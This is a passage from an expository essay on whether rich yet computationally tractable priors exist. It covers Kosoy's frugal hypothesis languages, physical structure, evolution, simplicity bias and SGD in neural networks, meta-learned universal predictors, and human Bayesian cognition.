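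The best reward the fast process can earn must also be a linear function of the target the slow process sets. In the example, it is 0.75 plus half the fraction of time the machine is broken. With a more complicated machine, the best reward would usually be nonlinear in the target, so the language would not allow the two processes to be combined.

There is also a less obvious limit on how much information the levels can exchange. The description has to list both the flat sides and the corners of the polytope of actions that the slow process receives, so that a computer can check that the levels match. A cube in 100 dimensions has only 200 sides but 2^100 corners, which is too many to list. So a slow process can respond to a few summary figures about the fast one, but in general not to a hundred separate ones.

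Side-by-side processes can influence each other only through a slower process that contains them. Parts that interact at the same speed, such as two football teams or the pieces on a chessboard, have to share one table, whose size is again exponential in the number of parts. This seems to me the most serious gap, because much of what an agent has to deal with involves interactions between things that move at similar speeds.

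The language also assumes that the agent can get from any state of a small MDP to any other, which rules out traps. The result covers only planning. Kosoy lists regret bounds for learning such environments as an open problem, first with unlimited computation and then with efficient algorithms. The language still needs a way to connect its states with what the agent observes.

Other researchers have combined MDPs in related ways. *Globally Optimal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (Infante, Jonsson and Gómez) divides the states into regions, defines subtasks for moving between the regions, and combines the solutions to estimate the value of every state. It deals with a special class of MDPs and assumes that the regions are given. *Categorical Semantics of Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Bakirtzis, Savvas and Topcu, 2025) uses category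 theory, the abstract mathematics of composition, to study the minimal assumptions under which models of tasks can be combined reliably. It aims to make task specification modular and safe, whereas Kosoy aims to make planning fast.

### Diagrams that build diagrams

Kosoy's second candidate, *string machines*, can express much more. A string machine is a diagram of boxes joined by wires, where each box is a small automaton that reads symbols and may write new ones for the next box. Kosoy designed the language to express hypotheses about computations, but it can also describe MDPs.

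For example, suppose we want to check whether a string of bits repeats with period 30. A single automaton has to store the last 30 bits, which takes more than a billion states. A diagram can instead use 30 boxes. The first checks that bits 1, 31, 61 and so on are equal, the second checks bits 2, 32, 62 and so on, and so forth. Each box needs about 90 states to track the position in the cycle and the value its bits must match, so the whole diagram needs about 2,700.

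The most unusual part is a box that receives a diagram through one of its wires and runs it. This can be used to compare two strings. Another box turns the first string into a chain of small boxes, each of which checks for one symbol and removes it. The first box then runs this chain on the second string, and the strings are equal if every check succeeds and nothing is left of the second string.

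If diagrams can build diagrams that build further diagrams, without limit, string machines can simulate any Turing machine, and all the computational problems of general programs return. Limiting the number of levels trades expressiveness for speed. But even without the special box, a diagram can produce extremely long strings. If a box doubles its output for every symbol it reads, 3 symbols become 8, a second such box turns 8 into 256, and a third turns 256 into about 10^77. A tractable version would have to restrict how fast boxes can make strings grow.

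Much of this theory is still a sketch, and Kosoy has acknowledged an error in one of the constructions. The agenda includes working out which complexity classes the restricted versions correspond to and how an agent could plan or learn with them. Ali Cataltepe, who worked with Kosoy, has since written about a way to account for running time in string machines.

*Infra-Bayesian logic*, the third candidate, is the least finished. A predicate such as "is open", which picks out a set of things in ordinary logic, here corresponds to a generalised set of probability distributions. A sentence can therefore combine a logical condition with limits on probabilities. Ideally, the logic could express claims such as "If the door is open, the robot gets through at least 80% of the time." This makes it a natural way to express incomplete models of an environment, but technical difficulties have kept Kosoy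 from fully defining what its sentences mean. A simpler version is fully defined but seems less suited to describing environments. There are hints that the logic's most basic part might be easier to compute with than ordinary propositional logic, but Kosoy calls this unclear.

### Progress since 2023

In a later note on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy described the search for a frugal language as "still very much open". The note mentions an unpublished draft on polytope-MDPs, which researchers mentored by Kosoy hoped to finish during 2025. It also mentions possible links to a mathematical theory of how systems compose, and announces preliminary results in what became the work on ambiguous predictions.

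One result in that work is relevant to our hundred objects. Suppose that their ten states are ordered, like readings on a dial, and that each hypothesis gives only a permitted range for each dial. There are 10^100 possible joint readings. But for any set of joint readings, at most 200 of its members are enough to determine the smallest ranges that cover it, because each dial needs only one reading for its lowest value and one for its highest. So few are enough because the hypotheses ignore how the dials move together. Kosoy bounds the number of mistakes partly by a quantity of this kind, which grows far more slowly than the number of joint readings.

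Hypotheses that leave some questions open can also be slow to learn. Kosoy shows that a learner can be forced to make 999 mistakes within a million steps when it has a thousand hypotheses, each of which fixes the answer to a different yes-or-no question and allows either answer to all the others. If each hypothesis answered every question, the limit would be about ten mistakes.

Kosoy's 2026 papers on sequence prediction also trade expressiveness for speed, but they don't cover planning. A funding proposal, *Theoretical research of inductive reasoning building on LTA*, describes a plan to use the work on frugal languages to find a better measure of simplicity than the length of the shortest program. That length is uncomputable and doesn't rank individual hypotheses properly.

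### Is the world built from parts?

All these languages would be useless in a world without the right structure. Smithe argues in slides on compositional models that the world is complicated but seems to be made of parts plugged together, so we might as well use this structure. Physics gives the idea some support.

Physical influences are local and take time to travel. If our hundred objects sit in a row and each affects only its neighbours at each step, what happens to one object over the next ten steps depends on at most 21 objects. This reduces 10^100 states to 10^21, which is still far too many. The laws of physics also seem to be the same everywhere. If all the objects follow the same law, they can share one table of 10,000 numbers, and each step provides a hundred observations of that law.

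Physics also looks simpler at larger scales. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, but somebody heating a room needs to know little more than the temperature. IAIFI, a research institute for physics and AI, mentions two methods that exploit this. Mean-field theory approximates a large system by its averages, and the renormalization group describes how physical laws change from one scale to another. Polytope-MDPs allow a similar simplification across timescales, since the slow process responds only to averages of the fast one.

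Locality and uniform laws can't be enough, because the row of cells that simulates a computer has both. The argument that our world is favourable therefore rests mainly on the separation of scales. That argument must also work where small causes have large effects.

Chaos is the obvious threat to predictability, but averages over a chaotic process can still be predictable. If we repeatedly double a number between 0 and 1, dropping the whole part each time, an error of one millionth also doubles at each step, so after 20 steps the forecast is worthless. Yet from almost any starting point, the number spends half its time below 1/2 in the long run. A slow process that responds only to such averages remains predictable, and rapid mixing helps because the averages settle sooner. Vastola (2020), in *Can Brazilian butterfly flaps destroy the universe?*, considers Laplace's demon, an imaginary being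 that predicts the whole future from the exact present. Chaos, quantum mechanics and the physical limits on computation leave a physical version of the demon with much weaker powers, and Vastola asks how this fits with a world that we find so comprehensible. Part of the answer may be that the things we can understand are mostly averages.

Averages fail when a single fast event changes the slow process, as when a spark burns down the factory. The agent can model fires as random events with a small monthly probability, which is reasonable unless the agent could have prevented the fire by paying attention to details that the model averages away.

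Computers are a harder case because they are designed so that details matter. One changed bit can alter everything a program does afterwards, and knowing the average number of ones in memory barely helps predict the output. One possible reply is that systems in which small changes have large, predictable effects rarely arise by accident. Somebody usually builds and maintains them, and so understands the important things about them. Kosoy, discussing this idea in 2018, was unsure how to formalise it or whether it was justified. It does seem true of ordinary software, which programmers divide into parts so that they can follow it. But it doesn't help an outsider predict the output of encryption, which its designers understand well and deliberately make unpredictable to others.

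Other agents cause a different problem because they remember. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that unless an agent can erase another's memory, the environment is irreversible. An agent that insults someone, for example, can't return to the state before the insult. Polytope-MDPs assume that the agent can always return to an earlier state, so strictly speaking they exclude any world with other people in it. A rival may also look for situations that a coarse model gets wrong. Crowds are easier to model, since the flow of traffic, for example, depends little on any one driver.

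The best available model of a single driver may be an incomplete one. In an example from Kosoy, the hypothesis describes how a car can move and leaves the driver's choices open. A parked car may stay where it is or pull away, but it can accelerate only so fast, and a reasoner can learn this without a theory of how drivers behave.

### Evolution as the source of the prior

Even in a favourable world, a suitable prior has to come from somewhere. Kosoy proposed in the same discussion that ours came from evolution. Evolution would have had trouble finding a prior with a very long description, and it would have favoured priors that give high probability to the patterns in nature that a creature with limited computing power can use. The creature must also learn quickly enough to act well, so the prior has to be approximately learnable. The result would be a *lossy compression* of physics, a short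 summary that keeps only what matters.

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, which is roughly 750 megabytes. That limits how much evolution can have built into us, but it leaves room for a very long list of special-purpose rules.

Kosoy's main evidence against such a list, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, is that people can write code and design rockets even though evolution selected them for things like gathering berries and running away from lions. A simple general method would explain success at such different tasks, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if intelligence were a collection of unrelated tricks, each selected for an old task.

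An intermediate position is plausible. A critic suggested that intelligence consists of many methods, each helping a little with a fairly broad range of tasks, and compared it to the human body, which has many useful features but no simple core. Kosoy answered that the body does have a simple core, roughly a spine and jointed limbs with fingers, and that the rest only makes it more efficient. Likewise, only a few of the mind's methods may matter if we ignore polynomial differences in speed. But a polynomial difference can determine whether an animal escapes a lion, so a prior that is good enough in Kosoy's sense might still need a long list of special methods to be usable.

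Rockets and code may also be weaker evidence than they seem, because people choose which problems to work on and how to set them up. Engineers divide a rocket into parts they can analyse separately, and they abandon designs that nobody can understand. So people could have built rockets even if their prior fits only the parts of the world where this approach works.

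## Are brains and neural networks evidence that such priors exist?

People learn languages, trades and sciences with brains of limited speed and memory. Large neural networks can translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems after training that consists largely of predicting the next word of a text. Both learn across many fields with bounded computation, so they may already rely on some rich and tractable prior. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy considers it plausible that deep learning algorithms, such as those that train *transformers* (the type of network behind today's language models), are already learning algorithms for the frugal universal prior. If so, a theory of deep learning would be another way to identify that prior. Kosoy gives this approach low priority, partly because many academics already work on it and partly because a breakthrough could make AI systems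 much more capable.

A system's success shows only that it predicts or acts well. It doesn't show that the system's forecasts approximate the posterior of some particular prior, or that this prior is rich. Good performance doesn't require a rich prior, since the context-tree agent played Pac-Man reasonably well with a memory of less than four moves. Calling a system Bayesian also means little unless we specify its prior, because practically any usable predictor matches a Bayesian with some prior. Even a network that always answers "one half" matches a Bayesian who is certain that the data are fair coin tosses.

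### One method or many?

Human success is evidence for a single tractable prior only if a single method accounts for most of it. In a 2018 exchange, Kosoy argued that one does, citing our success at tasks evolution never selected us for, such as designing rockets. Trial and error on prehistoric tasks has a reasonable chance of finding a simple general algorithm, because simple algorithms come up often, but a collection of unrelated tricks would succeed at modern tasks only by coincidence.

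For example, suppose that modern science poses 20 kinds of problem, and that each has a 10% chance of being solved by some old trick. The chance that old tricks solve all 20 is 10^-20. If evolution had even one chance in a thousand of finding a simple general algorithm, that algorithm would be a far better explanation.

This calculation assumes that the tricks are unrelated. The broader methods that Kosoy's critic proposed would do better. If five of them cover all 20 kinds of problem, and each has a 10% chance of carrying over to modern science, the chance of complete success is 10^-5. The simple algorithm is still ahead by a factor of a hundred. But the numbers are invented, and slightly different ones would reverse the result.

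The critic also said that the brain looks like an enormous kludge of heuristics. Kosoy replied that evolution certainly produced it by trial and error, but that it may contain a simple mathematical core, badly implemented and surrounded by old code. We don't know enough about how the brain works to rule this out.

Another difficulty is that people learn most of what they know from one another. The critic gave the example of ozone-damaging chemicals. Dealing with them took scientific and political knowledge that nobody is born with or could discover alone in a lifetime. A student who hears a 100-bit hypothesis from a teacher has to check one hypothesis instead of searching through 2^100. Rockets are therefore evidence of what a civilisation can discover over centuries and then teach. The computation involved is still bounded, but it is far more than a single brain performs.

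The exchange also raised the question of why good, simple priors existed for evolution to find, which remains open whichever view is right. An agent with unlimited computing power could start with the laws of physics, if they are simple, and calculate everything else. There is no similar argument for an agent with limited computing power.

One of Kosoy's suggestions was that nature is full of *analytic* functions, such as polynomials and sine waves. If we know an analytic function exactly on a small interval, we can work out its values everywhere else. An arbitrary program has no such property, because it may contain an instruction to behave differently outside the range we have tested. Kosoy thought that this might help to explain why neural networks work, but noted that a popular component of networks, the ReLU, isn't analytic. (It outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise,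 so its behaviour for positive inputs doesn't reveal its behaviour for negative ones.)

### The prior of an untrained network

A neural network computes its output by passing numbers through layers of simple units, and adjustable numbers called *weights* determine which function it computes. Training normally starts from random weights. This random choice defines a prior over functions, in which a function's probability is the chance that random weights produce it.

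Seven yes-or-no variables have 128 possible settings, so there are 2^128 functions that give a yes-or-no answer for each setting. If all these functions were equally probable, knowing the answers for 127 settings would give no information about the last one, so a reasoner could never generalise.

Random networks are much more likely to compute some functions than others. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews several lines of work that find a bias towards functions with short descriptions. For *perceptrons*, which are among the simplest networks, direct calculation shows a bias towards functions that give most inputs the same answer, and such functions have low complexity.

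The bias toward simple functions depends on how the random initial weights are chosen. If they vary too widely, deep networks with certain smooth units enter a chaotic regime, and the bias weakens. In the fully chaotic limit, all functions are equally probable. Choosing a network's design and the range of its initial weights therefore also means choosing a prior, and some choices make learning impossible.

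A bias towards simple functions doesn't make a prior rich, though. A function that always returns "yes" is as simple as possible, and no function of seven variables is a sophisticated model of the world.

*How do we build a general intelligence?* (Wilson, 2024) makes the much broader claim that a single prior biased towards low complexity can suffice for many kinds of real problems. The usual objection is the *no free lunch* theorem, which states that every learner does equally well on average if all datasets are equally probable. The reasoner who knows 127 answers and can't predict the last is in this situation. Wilson replies that real data are highly structured, and that different fields may share much of this structure.

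In support, Wilson reports that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, generates simple sequences with exponentially higher probability than complex ones. Such models have a similar bias even when their weights are random. Wilson also reports that *convolutional networks*, designed for images, provably generalise well on tables of data, where nearby entries need not be related as nearby pixels are. This suggests that part of their success comes from a general preference for simplicity.

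A bound shows how simplicity can lead to good predictions. Suppose that a hypothesis can be compressed to K bits and that we have n independent training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples is at most

training error rate + √((K · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The bound holds for all hypotheses at once, so we can choose one after seeing the data. If a trained network compresses to 10,000 bits, n is a million and δ is 1%, the square root is about 0.06. A network that is right on 95% of the training examples is then right on at least 89% of new ones. With only 10,000 examples, the square root is about 0.59, and the bound is too weak to be useful.

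The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound, so a network with billions of weights can still generalise if it compresses well. The bound applies to whatever hypothesis we have found, but it doesn't guarantee that a simple one with low training error exists, or that training will find it in reasonable time.

### Does training sample from the posterior?

We could, in principle, sample from the posterior of a random network by repeatedly drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that answer every training example correctly. With many examples, almost no networks would pass. In practice, engineers use *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which repeatedly changes the weights slightly to reduce the error on a few examples at a time.

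*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) estimates the probability that SGD ends with a particular function after reaching zero training error, using a series of standard networks and datasets. It compares this with the function's posterior probability under random weights, given the same training examples. The two probabilities correlate well. A tiny fraction of the possible functions accounts for most of the probability in both cases, and the correlation holds even within this fraction. The paper concludes that, to a first approximation, SGD behaves like Bayesian sampling in networks with a strong bias. The preference for simple functions would then come mainly from the network's prior, and the training method would matter less.

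*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes a more local connection between SGD and Bayesian inference. With a constant learning rate, SGD first moves towards a point of low error and then keeps bouncing around it. With suitable settings, the distribution of the points it visits approximates a posterior. This distribution is centred on one low point, so it doesn't cover very different hypotheses that fit equally well.

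These results matter for tractability because SGD takes far less computation than rejection sampling. But *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* makes the comparison only for training that reaches zero error, on tasks that networks can learn. Suppose instead that a pseudorandom function with a secret key produces the labels. A large enough network can compute this function, so with enough examples the posterior would favour it. If one-way functions exist, no efficient training method could reliably find it, so the correlation can't hold for everything a large network can represent.

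### Networks trained on samples from a prior

Researchers can also choose a prior and train a network to give the forecasts that prior implies. The coin from the beginning has a heads probability of either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal prior weight. We repeatedly choose one of the two probabilities at random, toss the coin four times, and train the network to predict each toss from the earlier ones. Of 162 million such sequences, about 27 million begin with three heads, and about 17 million of these continue with a fourth. The forecast with the lowest average log loss after three heads is therefore 17/27, which is also the Bayesian forecast.

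The same holds for every prior. A network with the lowest possible expected log loss makes the same forecasts as the Bayesian mixture, even though nobody computed a posterior during training. Researchers call this *meta-learning*, because the network learns how to learn from data it sees later. It seems promising for tractability because it requires only samples from the prior, which for many priors are easy to produce even when the posterior is hard to compute. Most of the computation happens during training, and each later forecast takes a single run of the network.

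Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried this first with the random tree sources that context tree weighting handles exactly. They trained five types of network in three sizes and tested them on 6,000 new sequences of 256 symbols. The largest transformers and the largest *LSTMs*, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, predicted about as well as the exact Bayesian average. In one example they show, the transformer's forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of the exact average.

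This is good evidence that a network can approximate the posterior of a known prior. But a fast exact algorithm already existed for that prior. The transformers also failed when the test sequences were 1,024 symbols long, four times as long as in training, while the LSTMs did better. An exact Bayesian average works at any length, so the transformers had learned the right forecasts only for sequences of the length they were trained on.

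Grau-Moya and colleagues then used a much broader prior. They generated random programs in a simple seven-instruction language that can in principle express any computation, and ran each program for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells. The networks learned to predict the programs' output. Larger networks predicted better, and all of them had a lower loss than a limit calculated from shortened versions of the programs. But this limit is loose, and nobody can compute Solomonoff's exact forecasts for comparison. The networks also did worse on the output of longer programs.

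The training used 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences. That is about 2^26, so a particular program with a prior probability of 2^-100 would almost certainly never have been sampled. Grau-Moya and colleagues remark that a program could in principle write the works of Shakespeare, but that such programs are extremely unlikely to be sampled. They improved their sampling method to get 137 times as many interesting programs, and they proved that this kind of change leaves the prior universal. However, a 137-fold increase makes up for only about 7 bits of program length.

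A network could still do well on programs it has never seen if it learned patterns that many programs share. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested this on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Transformers trained only on random programs were slightly more accurate on these tasks than random guessing. This shows some transfer, but too little to establish that the networks had learned a rich prior.

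### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in their input, without any change to their weights. Meta-learning offers an explanation for this *in-context learning*. A document usually has a topic, a style and a purpose that a reader has to infer from its opening, so a model trained to predict many documents learns to make such inferences. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite studies that explain in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference about a concept the examples share. They suggest that the abilities of language models may even be a sign that the models roughly approximate Solomonoff's method.

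One way to test this is to change the order of the examples. If a Bayesian believes the examples are independent draws from one unknown process, their order shouldn't affect the forecast. With a Beta prior where a = b = 1, for instance, the probability of heads after two heads and one tail, in any order, is 3/5. Conversely, by a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, a predictor that gives every reordering of a sequence the same probability, for sequences of any length, makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian with some prior over independent processes.

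A language model that gives different answers when the examples are reordered fails this test, so it isn't the Bayesian we imagined. It might still be approximating the posterior of a different prior, one in which order matters. Sentence order carries information in ordinary documents, so a model trained on them should take it into account. A fair test would therefore need a precise description of the prior, and nobody has one for all human writing.

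If language models approximate a posterior when they learn from their input, their prior is the result of training on an enormous amount of human text. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that people wrote this text about things they care about, whereas random programs need not give human tasks a high probability. But this also means that generations of people had already done much of the learning. We excluded a prior that puts all its weight on an excellent theory of physics for the same reason. Evidence of a simple prior that suits our world would have to come from what an untrained network and its training method can learn from data in general.

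### Good forecasts on average

A trained network only approximates the Bayesian mixture ξ, because its size is limited and its training is imperfect. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove that a network with nearly ideal average log loss also has nearly ideal average squared error. Specifically, if the network's total log loss, averaged over data drawn from ξ, exceeds that of ξ by at most η bits, then replacing ξ with the network increases the total squared error of the forecasts, averaged over the prior, by at most η · ln 2.

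In a single environment with weight w, the increase in error can be much larger, on the order of η/w. The following example shows why.

1. Suppose that η is 0.01 and that a deterministic environment has weight 2^-20. It begins with a string to which the mixture also gives a probability of about 2^-20.
2. Build a predictor that agrees with ξ everywhere except after this string. There, for as long as the data continue as in this environment, it gives fair odds for the next 10,000 symbols.
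3. This increases the log loss by at most 1 bit per changed forecast. But data from ξ begin with the string only about once in a million times, so the average increase is at most about 0.01 bits.
4. In the environment itself, the string always comes up. The predictor then guesses blindly for 10,000 symbols and loses 10,000 bits, while the mixture loses at most 20 bits over the whole sequence.

Li and Teng prove that infinitely many environments allow an error of this order under the universal prior. They used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, then checked and revised them.

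Cryptography provides a less contrived case. Suppose that one training sequence in a billion is the 256-bit output of a pseudorandom generator. A network that treats all these sequences as coin tosses loses at most 256 bits on each, which adds less than a millionth of a bit to its average loss, too little to notice in a training curve. A network can therefore have an excellent average score and still fail completely on one kind of simple process, and for a pseudorandom generator no efficient predictor could do better.

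The choice of universal machine also matters more for an approximate predictor than for an exact one. If two machines' description lengths differ by at most c bits, switching machines adds only about c bits to the loss of an exact mixture. For a network trained on one machine's programs and tested on another's, Li and Teng's bound includes the term 4^c · η, which is about a trillion times η when c = 20. The real error can be far below the bound, but the bound gives no reason to expect a network trained on one universal machine's programs to do well on another's.

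If designers know which rare environments matter, they can include more of them in training. Li and Teng show that if a family of environments gets 1% of the training data (η = 0.01), the extra error on that family is at most about 8, up to a constant factor, no matter how rare the family was under the original prior. They see this as an argument for targeted sampling and synthetic data. But these methods require somebody to know in advance which rare environments the network will face, so they can't replace a prior that already gives those environments enough weight.

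*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Sterkenburg's broader 2018 conclusion that no computable approximation to Solomonoff's method can have any of its optimality properties. Li and Teng's bounds fit this conclusion in one respect. A predictor that stayed within a fixed η of the universal mixture forever would learn every computable environment, which Putnam's argument shows no computable predictor can do. So any trained network's extra loss must eventually grow without bound.

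But this may take an extremely long time. The program for a network's defeating sequence contains the network itself, so if the network takes a billion bits to describe, the sequence has a weight of about 2 to the power of minus a billion. The sequence makes the average extra loss grow by only about that tiny fraction of a bit per symbol, which does not prevent a good approximation at realistic sequence lengths. Failure on simpler environments that are rare in training matters much more in practice.

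### A rich prior that training does not reach

We can also give a network a rich prior deliberately. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan et al., 2025) scores a transformer by the number of bits needed to describe its weights plus the number needed to describe the correct labels given its forecasts. Suppose 10,000 yes-or-no labels look random but follow a rule that takes 500 bits to write down. A network that memorises the labels needs about 10,000 bits, while one that computes the rule needs little more than 500 if the code for its weights is efficient enough.

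It is hard to find a code for weights that captures every kind of regularity. A code that gives short descriptions to small or repeated weights may give a long one to a network that computes a simple rule in an unusual way. Shaw and colleagues prove that suitable codes exist by showing that a transformer can simulate a universal Turing machine within limits on time and memory. The program enters as extra symbols at the start of the input, and the rest of the network acts as its interpreter. The code can then give the network a description the same length as the program. As the limits rise, the best achievable score approaches or beats the best score of any program, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the data.

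This prior has a very broad hypothesis class and favours short programs. Shaw and colleagues also constructed a smoother version of the score for use with gradient descent. To test it, they hand-designed a network that solves an algorithmic task. The score favoured this network, which has a short description and generalises well, but standard training methods starting from random weights did not find such a solution.

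The rich prior existed and its score identified a good hypothesis, but training failed to find that hypothesis. This is consistent with the evidence that SGD behaves like a Bayesian sampler, because the two results concern different priors. Under the prior of an untrained network, a function is probable if a large share of all possible weights produces it. Such functions are also easy for training to find, which is probably why SGD can sample well from this prior. Under the prior that Shaw and colleagues built, a function is probable if it has a short program, even if only a few settings of the weights compute it. If SGD samples well only when probable functions are easy to find, the bias that makes network training tractable may also exclude many simple programs.

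This failure is limited evidence, since a better training method might succeed, and Shaw and colleagues present the problem as a challenge for later work. They also concede that their guarantees do not ensure good performance in practice. Imitating a Turing machine makes poor use of a transformer's ability to calculate in parallel, and the constant in the theorem may be large compared with the size of a real dataset.

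### Do people approximate Bayesian inference?

Cognitive scientists often describe people as Bayesians who infer hidden causes from sparse and noisy data. These models predict human judgments well in many areas, including perception, language and reasoning about other people. But people also make systematic mistakes. Their estimates drift towards numbers they have just considered, even irrelevant ones, and they overestimate the probability of rare events with extreme consequences.

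Many people also choose answers in proportion to their posterior probabilities. If one answer has a probability of 70% and the other 30%, someone who does this is right 58% of the time, whereas always picking the more probable answer would make them right 70% of the time. One explanation is that people approximate the posterior with very few random samples. A person who draws a single sample and goes with it chooses each answer with its posterior probability. Stopping at one sample can be sensible if drawing more takes too much effort.

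Davis raises several objections to this picture in *Rational representations of uncertainty*. Drawing an unbiased sample from a posterior often takes as much computation as calculating the posterior exactly. Davis also cites Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, who argued in 2011 that even approximate answers are intractable for many common inference problems. And when approximate Bayesian inference is feasible, it may not be the best use of limited computation. Davis cites work by Thomas Icard which found that non-Bayesian heuristics can sometimes do better with the same resources.

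These hardness results cover every problem of a given form, and people may face only the easier ones. A theory that attributes Bayesian inference to people would then have to specify what makes their problems easy. Davis mentions a result by Mark Blokpoel and colleagues that a common inference problem, intractable in general, becomes tractable if one fixes both the number of hidden variables and how certain the most probable explanation is. A person can often guess why a friend is smiling because there are few candidate causes and one stands out. When many causes interact and none stands out, the theory would predict that people do badly or think about the problem differently.

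Davis suggests that people may choose representations that already allow tractable inference, whereas others assume that people start with a full model and then approximate. For example, someone in a shopping mall might want to predict where a stranger will walk next. The observer could remember typical routes and predict each step directly from the previous ones. This is quick, but knowing the usual routes in a grocery store is little help at an airport. The observer could instead represent the stranger's goals and preferences. Knowing that somebody likes hamburgers helps to predict their behaviour in both places, but working out goals from footsteps takes more computation.

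The observer faces a small version of the trade-off between rich and tractable priors. If people switch between representations to suit the task, their success shows that many priors can be tractable where they are needed, but it doesn't show whether any one of them is rich. People would also need a way to build new representations for unfamiliar situations, which could be the simple core that Kosoy has in mind or another collection of heuristics. Davis argues that theories of cognition should explain how people develop their representations, but works through only a simplified case in which the observer makes a single prediction.
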